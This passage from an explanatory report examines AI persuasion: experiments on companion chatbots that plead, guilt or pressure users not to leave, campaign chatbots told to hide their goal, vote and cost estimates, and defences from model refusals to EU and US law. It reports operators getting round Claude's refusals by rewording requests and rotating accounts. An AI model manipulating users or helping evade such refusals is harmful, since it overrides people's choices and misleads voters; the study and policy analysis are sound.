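The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people in the conversation. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The software chose one of six replies at random, and participants could leave or continue for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
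| --- | --- | --- |
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint at something still to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Saying it is too soon to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claiming to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five appeals delayed people, and the delays are very unlikely to be due to chance. The largest effect was 82 seconds. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold, a ratio that is so large because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye.

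People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, while the other appeals tended to make them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, three-quarters of the participants said again that they wanted to leave. Many kept talking just to be polite, and some reassured the character that they would be back.

The comparison with a polite goodbye may overstate the effect of the appeals. "Take care" closes a conversation, while any question or unfinished remark invites an answer. People might have stayed almost as long if the character had asked a harmless question about their weekend plans. The experiment didn't test such a reply, so it can't separate the effect of emotional pressure from that of not ending the conversation. The participants also said goodbye because the software told them to, and they may have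 been in less of a hurry than someone who needs to sleep.

The appeals may also drive customers away. In the final experiment, people who saw them were more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app, and to say they would criticise it to others. These effects were strongest for needy and coercive messages. The plans to leave or criticise the app are stated intentions, which a company that measures only session length wouldn't notice.

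### When the comfort is real

Many people value these companions. Earlier work by De Freitas and others found that talking to one can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Volunteers in the romance-baiting experiment similarly praised their AI partner, with one calling it "a very good listener". Calling this manipulation might seem patronising if people get something they want.

But comfort can be real and still be used to deceive. The volunteer's good listener was following an agenda that the researchers had taken from scammers. Lonely people on the fake dating apps may also have enjoyed their conversations, but they were paying for the chance to meet someone, and the studio knew that most of the characters could never meet them. Their enjoyment depended on a lie, and they would probably have left if they had known the truth.

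With a companion app, the user has no such false belief, so whether the app is manipulative depends on how the company uses the attachment. A sympathetic conversation after a bad day gives users what they came for. Pleading messages when they try to log off work against what they have just said they want, and users don't seem to enjoy them either. The comfort the app provides doesn't excuse the pleading, just as being a good doctor doesn't entitle someone to make patients feel guilty about going home.

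Defenders of the apps can reply that friends also say "leaving already?", and that a companion who never minded would be a poor imitation of a friend. Some users surely want a character that misses them. That is a good reason to let people choose one, but it doesn't justify giving one to everyone, including people who would turn the behaviour off. The charge of manipulation would be much weaker if users could switch the behaviour off as easily as they switched it on.

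Users' attachment to a chatbot also gives the company that runs it power over them, even when every message is kind. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with something like grief. They couldn't take the character to a competitor, and the company could change it at any time. A person in that position might accept a higher price, or advice they would question from anyone else.

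The experiments provide the least evidence about long-term users. In De Freitas's test, guilt didn't explain why people stayed, but the researchers hadn't expected it to, because the participants had known the character for only 15 minutes. Guilt usually depends on an established bond, such as the one someone has after talking to the same companion every night for two years.

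## From changed minds to advantage: reach, cost and competition

A romance scammer can make a living from a few convinced people. A political campaign has to change enough minds to affect a result, while its opponents try to change them back. A rough estimate of how many votes a persuasive chatbot could move needs four numbers:

votes moved = voters × share who have the conversation × effect × share of the effect that lasts

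### Estimating the votes

Take an electorate of one million. Suppose that a conversation wins over 10 more people in every 100, and that a third of this effect lasts until they vote. The 10 comes from Canada and Poland, where Waldron reports that chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points, and a third is roughly what several experiments found after a month. If one voter in 200 has the conversation, the result is:

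1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.10 × ⅓ ≈ 167 votes

If one voter in five has it, the same chatbot moves about 6,667 votes.

Both estimates are generous. The 10 points were measured on a preference scale, and someone who moves from 20 to 30 out of 100 still prefers the same candidate. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate also had less room to move towards that candidate than opponents did. A chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. At that rate, reaching one voter in five would yield 2,600 votes.

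Doubling any term doubles the result, so the term that could vary most in practice matters most. Reach could vary the most proportionally, from well below 1% to 20% or more. Measured effects on people who started out opposed range from 1.5 points, for likely Harris voters hearing the case for Trump, to about 26 points, for people hearing the liberal side of two policy issues. The share of the effect that lasts ranges from about 40% after one month to about 15% after several months.

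The available figures suggest that reach is still low. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for this purpose. A May poll of registered voters had suggested a higher figure, with 15% planning to seek political information from chatbots (CaucusAI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*). Many more people probably saw AI summaries above their search results.

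Asking a chatbot a question is also very different from hearing it argue for a candidate. Bode and Groome describe an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, in which 5% to 18% of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most of these were requests for facts, such as the election date, and far fewer were requests for a judgement, such as whom to vote for.

Campaigns can try to start the conversations themselves. Deseret News (2026) describes Convos, a company that sends mass text messages for campaigns, hoping voters will reply and chat with an AI model trained on the candidate's material. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that as this spreads, chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. But WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political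 text messages using AI* reports that some people in the political texting business consider texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve. A campaign can text a million people cheaply, but only those who reply and keep talking count towards its reach.

### A rival with the same tools

If two campaigns, A and B, both use chatbots, A's gain depends on the difference between them:

A's net votes = voters × share that lasts × (A's reach × A's effect − B's reach × B's effect)

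When campaigns A and B each reach a fifth of the electorate with a 10-point effect, the net gain is zero. If B reaches only 15%, A gains about 1,667 votes. A campaign that gave up its chatbot while its rival still reached a fifth of the electorate would lose 6,667 votes, so neither can safely stop. Both may therefore keep paying companies for chatbot conversations that give neither campaign an advantage.

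American parties seem to have similar tools. In a 2026 survey of campaign consultants, 59% said they used AI at least weekly (FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*). Democrats have invested more in campaign technology. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) reports that a progressive fund had invested $50 million since 2017, while a Republican counterpart had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022. But experts told WNYC that Republicans were adopting AI faster.

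Equal spending might still produce unequal effects. In the late 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 26 percentage points when it argued the liberal side of two issues and by 12 when it argued the conservative side. The other three models were also more persuasive on the liberal side. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, so people with conservative views heard the liberal arguments, and vice versa. The conservative participants may have been easier to persuade, the models may argue better for liberal policies, or these two issues may just have been unusual.

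### What a persuaded voter costs

Researchers have also tried to estimate what these conversations cost. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) first ran two experiments with 10,417 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as videos made by human advocates. In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

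To price real conversations, they then spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people sent it at least one message. A second set of advertisements offered a dollar for taking part. They also priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the lasting effect on that person.

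| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

According to *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026), the published version of the paper gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

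The comparison depends heavily on the third column. People in an experiment have to watch the video, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of its effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because field experiments often find tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100.

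They made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they noticed that people who came through Meta seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the Prolific participants. If real conversations worked half as well as those in the experiments, the chatbot would cost $96 to $148 per persuaded voter and lose most or all of its advantage. They also counted a single message as a conversation, which is a lenient standard. Counting only people who wrote at least two messages raises the $53 figure to about $73.

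Better models have probably lowered these costs since. In the 2026 paper, chatbots had about one and a half times the immediate effect of a campaign video on the same immigration question. If the extra effect lasts equally well, the cost per persuaded voter falls by a third, which isn't nearly enough to make up for the difference between 1% and 14%. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a policy on student fees, and winning that support is probably easier than changing a vote for president.

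The paper concludes that traditional methods are much easier to scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for an estimated 5,500 votes. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would yield about 57,000 votes at that rate, while a month of YouTube advertisements seen by 42 million people would yield 21,000.

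Per million people who see the advertisement, that is about 440 votes for the chatbot and 500 for YouTube, a small difference in scale. The traditional advertisement clearly wins only if it works better than the 1% assumption allows, and then it is also far cheaper. The paper's two main conclusions therefore don't fit together well. Chatbots are somewhat cheaper and scale about as well if the lowest expert estimate is right, but advertisements are cheaper and scale better if the median estimate is right.

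A rich campaign still has an advantage when chatbots are cheap, because it can buy more of the advertisements that find people willing to talk to them. Each Meta conversation cost $3.68, of which only about 5 cents went on running the model and nearly all the rest on those advertisements. Bailey and Torres (2025), however, argue in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that cheap chatbots will help campaigns with little money by replacing work that used to require a large staff.

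### The case that the fears are overblown

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier argued that concerns about AI and misinformation were exaggerated. Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections in a 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

They first argue that demand for misinformation is limited. Misinformation was free and plentiful before AI, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. Most of its audience is a small group who go looking for it, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions. Producing more adds little if those people can already find all they want. The French agency's 8,913 articles drew little visible reaction, which fits this argument well.

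It is less convincing when people don't have to go looking. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 850,000 people viewed the fake video about James Talarico in its first day, though nobody knows how many believed it.

Simon, Altay and Mercier add that people see far more reliable news than misinformation. For misinformation to overtake it, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news. This is a good answer to the fear that the public will lose track of what is true. It applies much less to elections, because a campaign can win by misleading a few thousand people while everyone else stays well informed.

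Their point about attention has held up best. AI makes messages cheaper to produce, but somebody still has to pay to show them to people. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). That averages over $600,000 per advertisement, presumably almost all for airtime.

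The argument that persuasion is hard is now somewhat weaker. Simon and Altay cite a field experiment in which about 1.7 million voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. In 2025 they could also cite the cost experiments as evidence that chatbots were no better than good existing messages. Newer models have since outperformed both campaign advertisements and elite debaters. Advertisements still have little effect, but a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot changes many people's answers, at least for a few weeks.

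Simon and Altay also suggested that chatbots might be more persuasive when the evidence supported them. They noted that one chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones. Later experiments suggest this isn't a reliable safeguard, because chatbots that were allowed to lie promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as they debunked them.

On quality, they argue that people judge a video mainly by who shares it, so a poor recording from the BBC will have more influence than a perfect one from an unknown account. They add that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy. That is usually true of social media posts, but AI-polished writing helped the invented journalists get published in existing outlets, which made their articles more credible.

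Their doubts about personalised messages still hold, since tailoring adds little. Their 2023 paper also dismissed the idea of chatbots forming relationships with people on a large scale as "entirely speculative". By April 2026 a Chinese studio was doing this to earn fees, rather than to win votes, using thousands of invented characters on dating apps.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Several operations that AI companies have exposed were in countries without those conditions, including the Central African Republic and Bangladesh. Researchers have run hardly any of the large persuasion experiments in such countries.

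### When the gains would not cancel

One side might have a more persuasive model. In the 2026 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 16.7 percentage points on the minimum wage, and Grok 4 moved them by 10.7. If one campaign used Claude and the other used Grok, each reached 200,000 voters, and a third of the effect lasted, the campaign using Claude would gain about 4,000 more votes than the other. But campaigns can usually rent the same commercial models, or train a small open one to persuade. This advantage would last only if a company refused to serve one side or kept its best model for itself.

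A campaign may also gain by lying when its opponent won't, especially if its honest case is weak. Timing matters too. The false accusation against Talarico appeared the day after early voting began, so some people could have voted before they saw a correction. An opponent who lied in response might win back the votes, but that wouldn't undo the harm to voters, who would then be misled by both sides.

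Control of a popular assistant is the hardest advantage for a rival to match. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots every day, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Suppose that half of them use the same assistant, and that its owner shifts their votes by 1 percentage point, the uncertain estimate from the eight-week stealth experiment on basic income. In an electorate of one million, that is:

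1,000,000 × 0.125 × 0.01 = 1,250 votes

The true effect could be zero, and opinions about candidates may be harder to shift than opinions about basic income. But the owner would pay nothing to find these voters, and its opponents couldn't buy the same access. Chen and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that malicious actors who gained control of such systems could exploit people's reliance on them in the same way.

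In a close contest, even a small gain can decide the result. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. At a reach of 0.5%, the formula gives about 1,000 votes for an electorate of that size, and each vote taken directly from an opponent changes the margin by two. But campaigns rarely know in advance which contest will be so close, so they would have to pay for conversations in many places where a thousand votes make no difference.

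Fraud and fundraising can succeed by persuading very few people. If a scammer contacts a million people and persuades one in 10,000 to pay $5,000, the scammer takes $500,000. Changing the same number of votes, 100, would hardly ever change the result of an election with a million voters. The scammer also keeps the money when other scammers succeed. Political donations work partly the same way. If two parties each use AI to raise an extra million dollars, both have the money, even if the advertisements they buy with it cancel each other out.

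### What post-election assessments can establish

Simon and Altay conclude that AI didn't have the outsized effects predicted for the 2024 elections. It was still used for disinformation, foreign interference and attempts to suppress voting, as Jackson and Harper (2025) describe in *Promise and Peril*. But 2024 was a poor test of persuasive chatbots, because few campaigns used them. A report that year from Higher Ground Labs, a progressive investment fund, found that most Democratic campaign teams used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails and managing events.

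Campaigns used AI more in 2026, but the early assessments still don't measure its effect on votes. Bode and Groome summarise the work of researchers who met a few days before the midterms and so couldn't have analysed the results. These researchers studied what people ask chatbots and how good the answers are. In an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were mostly 92% to 95% accurate.

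The models did worse in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Wrong answers about eligibility or polling places could stop people from voting. If these errors mostly affect Spanish speakers, the parties may not lose votes equally, so one could benefit without anyone intending it.

An effect of the likely size is very hard to detect in election results. Moving 6,667 votes in an electorate of one million changes a candidate's share by about two-thirds of a percentage point, while a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. The economy, the candidates and the rest of the campaign also affect the result. Analysts would probably notice if AI had moved every race by 10 points, because the results would differ so much from polls and past voting, but they could easily miss a half-point shift in one district.

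A large field experiment could do better. Before the 2020 presidential election, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. An AI company could switch off its assistant's answers about candidates for a random group of consenting users, then compare their opinions and turnout with everyone else's. Outsiders can't run that test without the company's help, even though the company's own influence most needs measuring.

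## What detection, labels and laws achieve

An AI developer can refuse to write a manipulative message, a platform can remove it, a warning can prepare the people who will see it, and a court can punish the sender. These defences act at different stages between using AI and gaining an advantage from it, so an operator who gets past one may still fail at the next.

### Refusals and bans

Developers can act first by having their models refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic reports that this only partly worked. In the Central African Republic, an operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator used a vaguer story with anonymous sources instead. The Malaysian platform's operators softened the wording of requests that Claude had refused and kept building. The refusals probably made the output less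 harmful in both cases, but they didn't end either operation.

Developers often have little reason to refuse a single request, because a translation or a batch of headlines looks much the same whoever asks for it. They have to look for patterns across many requests and then close the account, and by then the operator may have produced a great deal. Sometimes developers need outside help to notice an operation. Anthropic first identified the Central African operation after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner.

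Banned operators also come back. The man behind the Bangladeshi fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects him to try again. OpenAI exposed the Russian "Stop News" operation in October 2024, then found it a year later running the same supposed news outlets and using other companies' tools for some of its videos. The exposure did have some effect, as VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence, saw the operation's use of AI images fall drastically afterwards. The operation's main account on X still had only 172 followers.

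OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes several other groups that combined models from different developers. When one company bans such a group, the group loses some time and one of its tools, but a ban does not affect an operator who runs an open model on their own computers.

Users can also get around some image generators' safeguards by switching to another tool or version. Ahmed describes tools that accepted a request for fake election pictures but silently left out the incriminating detail, which another company's tool then added. One version of ChatGPT kept marking a forged government memo as fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. OpenAI has since corrected this, which suggests that some of these failures are fairly easy to fix.

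### Who tests for manipulation before release

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. A policy researcher at RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

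European rules have since brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation". Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign must assess this risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore lists it, but calls the company's approach "exploratory" and sets no thresholds. For each of the other risks, it defines three tiers of danger. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which are much better suited to judging a cyberattack than an attempt to mislead voters.

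According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but it did so because of a model's hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the framework's April 2025 version.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework tracks. Its large study of manipulative tactics is one way to measure this capability. Meta tests new models for their ability to help with fraud, but it declined to sign the European code.

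OpenAI mainly argues that monitoring models after release does more against influence operations than testing them beforehand. This is reasonable for fake newsrooms, which need only ordinary writing ability and depend mostly on distribution to succeed. It is weaker for persuasive conversation, which researchers can measure before release and have measured many times. Monitoring also can't protect users if the company doing it decides to steer them through its own assistant.

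### Takedowns

Meta says it removes networks for deception and coordination, whatever opinions they express. By its own account, disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them".

Doppelganger, the most persistent Russian influence operation that Meta tracks, is an example of displacement. After years of removals, the people behind it added smaller, distinct campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. They also continued a high-volume advertising campaign in France and Germany and extended it to Hungary before the election there. Operators who start again spend money and lose followers, so takedowns can keep an operation small without ending it. Takedowns are less effective against a single item that spreads quickly. X suspended the account behind the false accusation against James Talarico only after the video had spread.

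### Provenance marks and detectors

A provenance mark is information in a file that records how someone made the file. It can be signed data attached to the file or a watermark, which is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice. If the mark is secure, finding it shows that a particular tool made the file. Its absence shows very little, because a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark, and attached data often disappears when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the file.

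Platforms also have to look for the marks and show the result. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real footage, and it put the notice in the description. California's transparency law also requires companies to offer the public free detection tools, but most chatbots in the Brennan Center's follow-up test ignored the marks.

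Detectors try to recognise AI output without a mark. Two error rates matter: how much AI material a detector misses, and how often it accuses a person. OpenAI's own text detector, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, of which AI wrote 100:

- correct flags = 0.26 × 100 = 26
- false flags = 0.09 × 900 = 81

OpenAI's 2023 detector identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. If one in ten posts were AI-written, about three-quarters of its accusations would be wrong. OpenAI withdrew the tool after six months. Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. Platforms may especially need to protect these people from false accusations of being foreign bots.

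Text detectors have improved a lot. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reported in 2025 that the best commercial detector they tested made almost no mistakes on medium and long passages. But crowds of fake accounts mostly write short posts, which are harder to classify. Detectors for pictures, sound and video have performed poorly outside the laboratory. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on deepfakes that circulated in 2024 than on older academic test sets. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

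Even a perfect detector would identify only the use of AI, when what matters is whether the content is deceptive. Millions of people use AI to polish honest posts, and the Russian operators' forged emails to Peruvian schools would have been just as deceptive if a person had written them.

### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Most people in the labelled groups believed the label, but it didn't significantly change how persuasive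 the message was.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations just before the EU's labelling rules took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the information on the screen around it varied.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
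| --- | --- |
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and actual instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because it gave people almost no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did give people new information, and those who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they didn't get noticeably angrier. The instructions' estimated effect was protective for all 60 policies.

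The disclosure also revealed that the campaign had told the chatbot to hide its goal. Participants already knew that a campaign for the policy was contacting them, so learning about the concealment may have caused much of the drop in the campaign's effect. Disclosure might reduce an honest campaign's effect by less than half, but the experiment didn't test this.

Warning people about AI persuasion can help protect them without the manipulator's cooperation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Some were first told that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in views by 48% (± about 11 percentage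 points) and didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit.

The "roughly one-half" figure is uncertain. It comes from averaging the percentage reductions across 32 comparisons, which gives 48%. Measured in points, the average reduction was about 2, while people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which would make the reduction only about a quarter. The two averages probably weight the experiments differently. The warning clearly helped, but it is unclear how much it would help in ordinary use, especially since people saw it immediately before the conversation.

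Other warnings have done little to reduce AI's influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people who had been in a dispute discussed it with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings that the chatbot was sycophantic (that it flattered and agreed with them) changed how they saw it but not how much it influenced them. People have much less reason to resist a chatbot that tells them they are right than one that tells them they are wrong. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment also left most of the chatbot's influence intact, as did warnings about biased writing assistants.

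Inoculation teaches people to recognise manipulative tactics before they encounter them. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made short videos about tactics such as emotional language and false choices, and in 2022 they reported testing them as YouTube advertisements. Viewers became about 5% better at recognising the tactics. This is a small gain from a cheap advertisement, but people who recognise a tactic in a quiz may still fall for it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface that shows users a language model's manipulative tactics. Such tools may become less effective with use, since people learn to ignore security warnings they see every day.

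Warnings can also make people distrust accurate information. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that labelling science posts as AI-generated made correct ones less credible and false ones more credible. Arguments based on good evidence may be fairly resistant to this effect. In the experiments on conspiracy theories described earlier, a chatbot that argued with facts worked about as well when people knew it would try to change their minds. If that holds more widely, warnings would weaken poor arguments more than good ones.

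### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. All of these conditions must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
3. As a result, people take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
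4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rule covers techniques with the "aim or effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can break it without meaning to. This matters for systems that learn to manipulate by trial and error. But the technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and it isn't obvious whose purpose counts when software found the technique by itself.

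The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of AI systems that generate content must put machine-readable marks in the output. Anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or altered it.

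In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other duties, but it left Article 50 largely unchanged, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The main exception was a delay for the machine-readable marks, which generators already on the market in August had until December 2 to add (Compliance Hub). All Article 50 duties therefore now apply (as of December 5, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, and companies don't have to label material they published before the rules began (FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation).

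Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, points out that the labelling rule exempts AI-assisted text that a person reviews before publication. The exemption is sensible for newspapers, but a propaganda outlet with editors could also use it to comply with the rule without labelling anything. In the Russian state-media cases that Anthropic describes, professionally edited newsrooms used Claude as a kind of sub-editor.

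### Two cases under the EU test

One chatbot secretly promoted certain books, while a chatbot like the tram campaign's openly gives voters true facts for one side. The verdicts on these two cases are inferences from the text of Article 5.

| Condition | Secretly promoted book | One-sided political chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes | Probably not, if voters know whose it is |
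| Impaired ability to decide | Probably | Unclear, since it supplies some facts and omits others |
| A different decision | Yes, for some buyers | Yes, for some voters |
| Significant harm | Probably not | Unclear what would count |

The book case meets the third condition for many people. When the chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books, 40.7% of people chose one, compared with 26.8% when it described the books neutrally. So about a third of those who chose a sponsored book (13.9 out of 40.7) would probably have chosen something else without the promotion. But one unwanted ebook is not a significant harm, and Salvi and colleagues found that steered buyers kept their books about as often as other buyers did. Such a sale is therefore probably legal under Article 5, although EU consumer law separately restricts hidden advertising.

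Whether the harm is significant could depend on scale. The Act's preamble says that harm can accumulate over time, and under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe, widespread and lasting it is. If an assistant costs each of ten million people three euros, no buyer suffers much, but together they lose €30 million. It is debatable whether that makes the harm significant, and whether a rival publisher's lost sales count. If the product were a pension, a single bad choice could cause significant harm.

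The Act is harder to apply to the political chatbot. If a campaign hid its sponsorship, it would meet the first condition, but a regulator would still have to identify the harm a voter suffers by voting for a tram. Treating the "wrong" result as harm would let officials decide which votes are mistakes. A regulator could more plausibly cite harm to the democratic process, but the Act refers to harm to persons or groups, and it isn't clear that misleading an electorate about trams causes that kind of harm.

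Two other sets of rules come closer. The AI Act classes systems intended to influence votes as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but the EU has postponed those duties until December 2027. The EU's political advertising regulation requires advertisers to name their sponsors, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say it doesn't govern chatbots. For now, a campaign can satisfy Article 50 with the label that had no effect in their experiment, and doesn't have to provide the disclosure that halved the chatbot's influence.

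### Election deepfakes and free speech in the US

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Stanford HAI notes that two labelling bills introduced in Congress in 2023 did not pass. But 29 states have election deepfake laws, and most of those states require a disclaimer or prohibit certain deceptive fakes in the weeks before a vote.

California's experience shows how courts may treat broader laws against deceptive election content. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice of Kamala Harris mocked her own candidacy. The state then passed one law allowing people to sue over deceptive election content and another requiring large platforms to remove or label it. Kohls challenged both. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label it required on parodies would have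 filled the entire screen of Kohls's video. In August 2025 the judge struck down the first law because it violated free speech, and the second because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

His rulings don't bind courts in other states. In January 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota refused to suspend a similar law there because one challenger lacked standing and the other had waited too long. She didn't decide whether the law violates free speech.

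Laws against specific conduct have a stronger legal basis. The Federal Communications Commission fined the operative behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. The rule against this would have applied equally if a human impressionist had recorded them. However, a jury acquitted the operative of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

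### The burden on lawful speech

Critics object that rules like these mostly restrain people who obey them. A satirist has to spoil the joke with a label or risk a lawsuit, while a Russian operator ignores the law. Advocacy groups may also be unable to reach people through platforms that decide compliance isn't worth the trouble. This has already happened in Europe, where Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in October 2025 because of the new regulation, and small campaigns, like all others, lost a cheap way to reach voters.

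Defenders of these laws can reply that the rules needn't restrict opinions. A law can target false information about when to vote, impersonation meant to deceive, and hidden sponsorship. The EU also lets makers of obviously satirical work disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't hamper enjoyment of the work. Satire also doesn't always stay recognisable. Kohls called his video a parody, but Elon Musk shared it with his followers without saying it was one.

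Disclosing a chatbot's purpose can still hurt honest campaigns. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions thought less of the campaign's methods and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. A health agency that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction. But people normally take a speaker's purpose into account, and a campaign isn't entitled to the extra votes it wins by hiding its purpose.

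The reply is weaker against operators who lie about their purpose, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could compare a registered campaign's statement with its chatbot's instructions. If a campaign never registered, the auditor would first have to find its chatbot.
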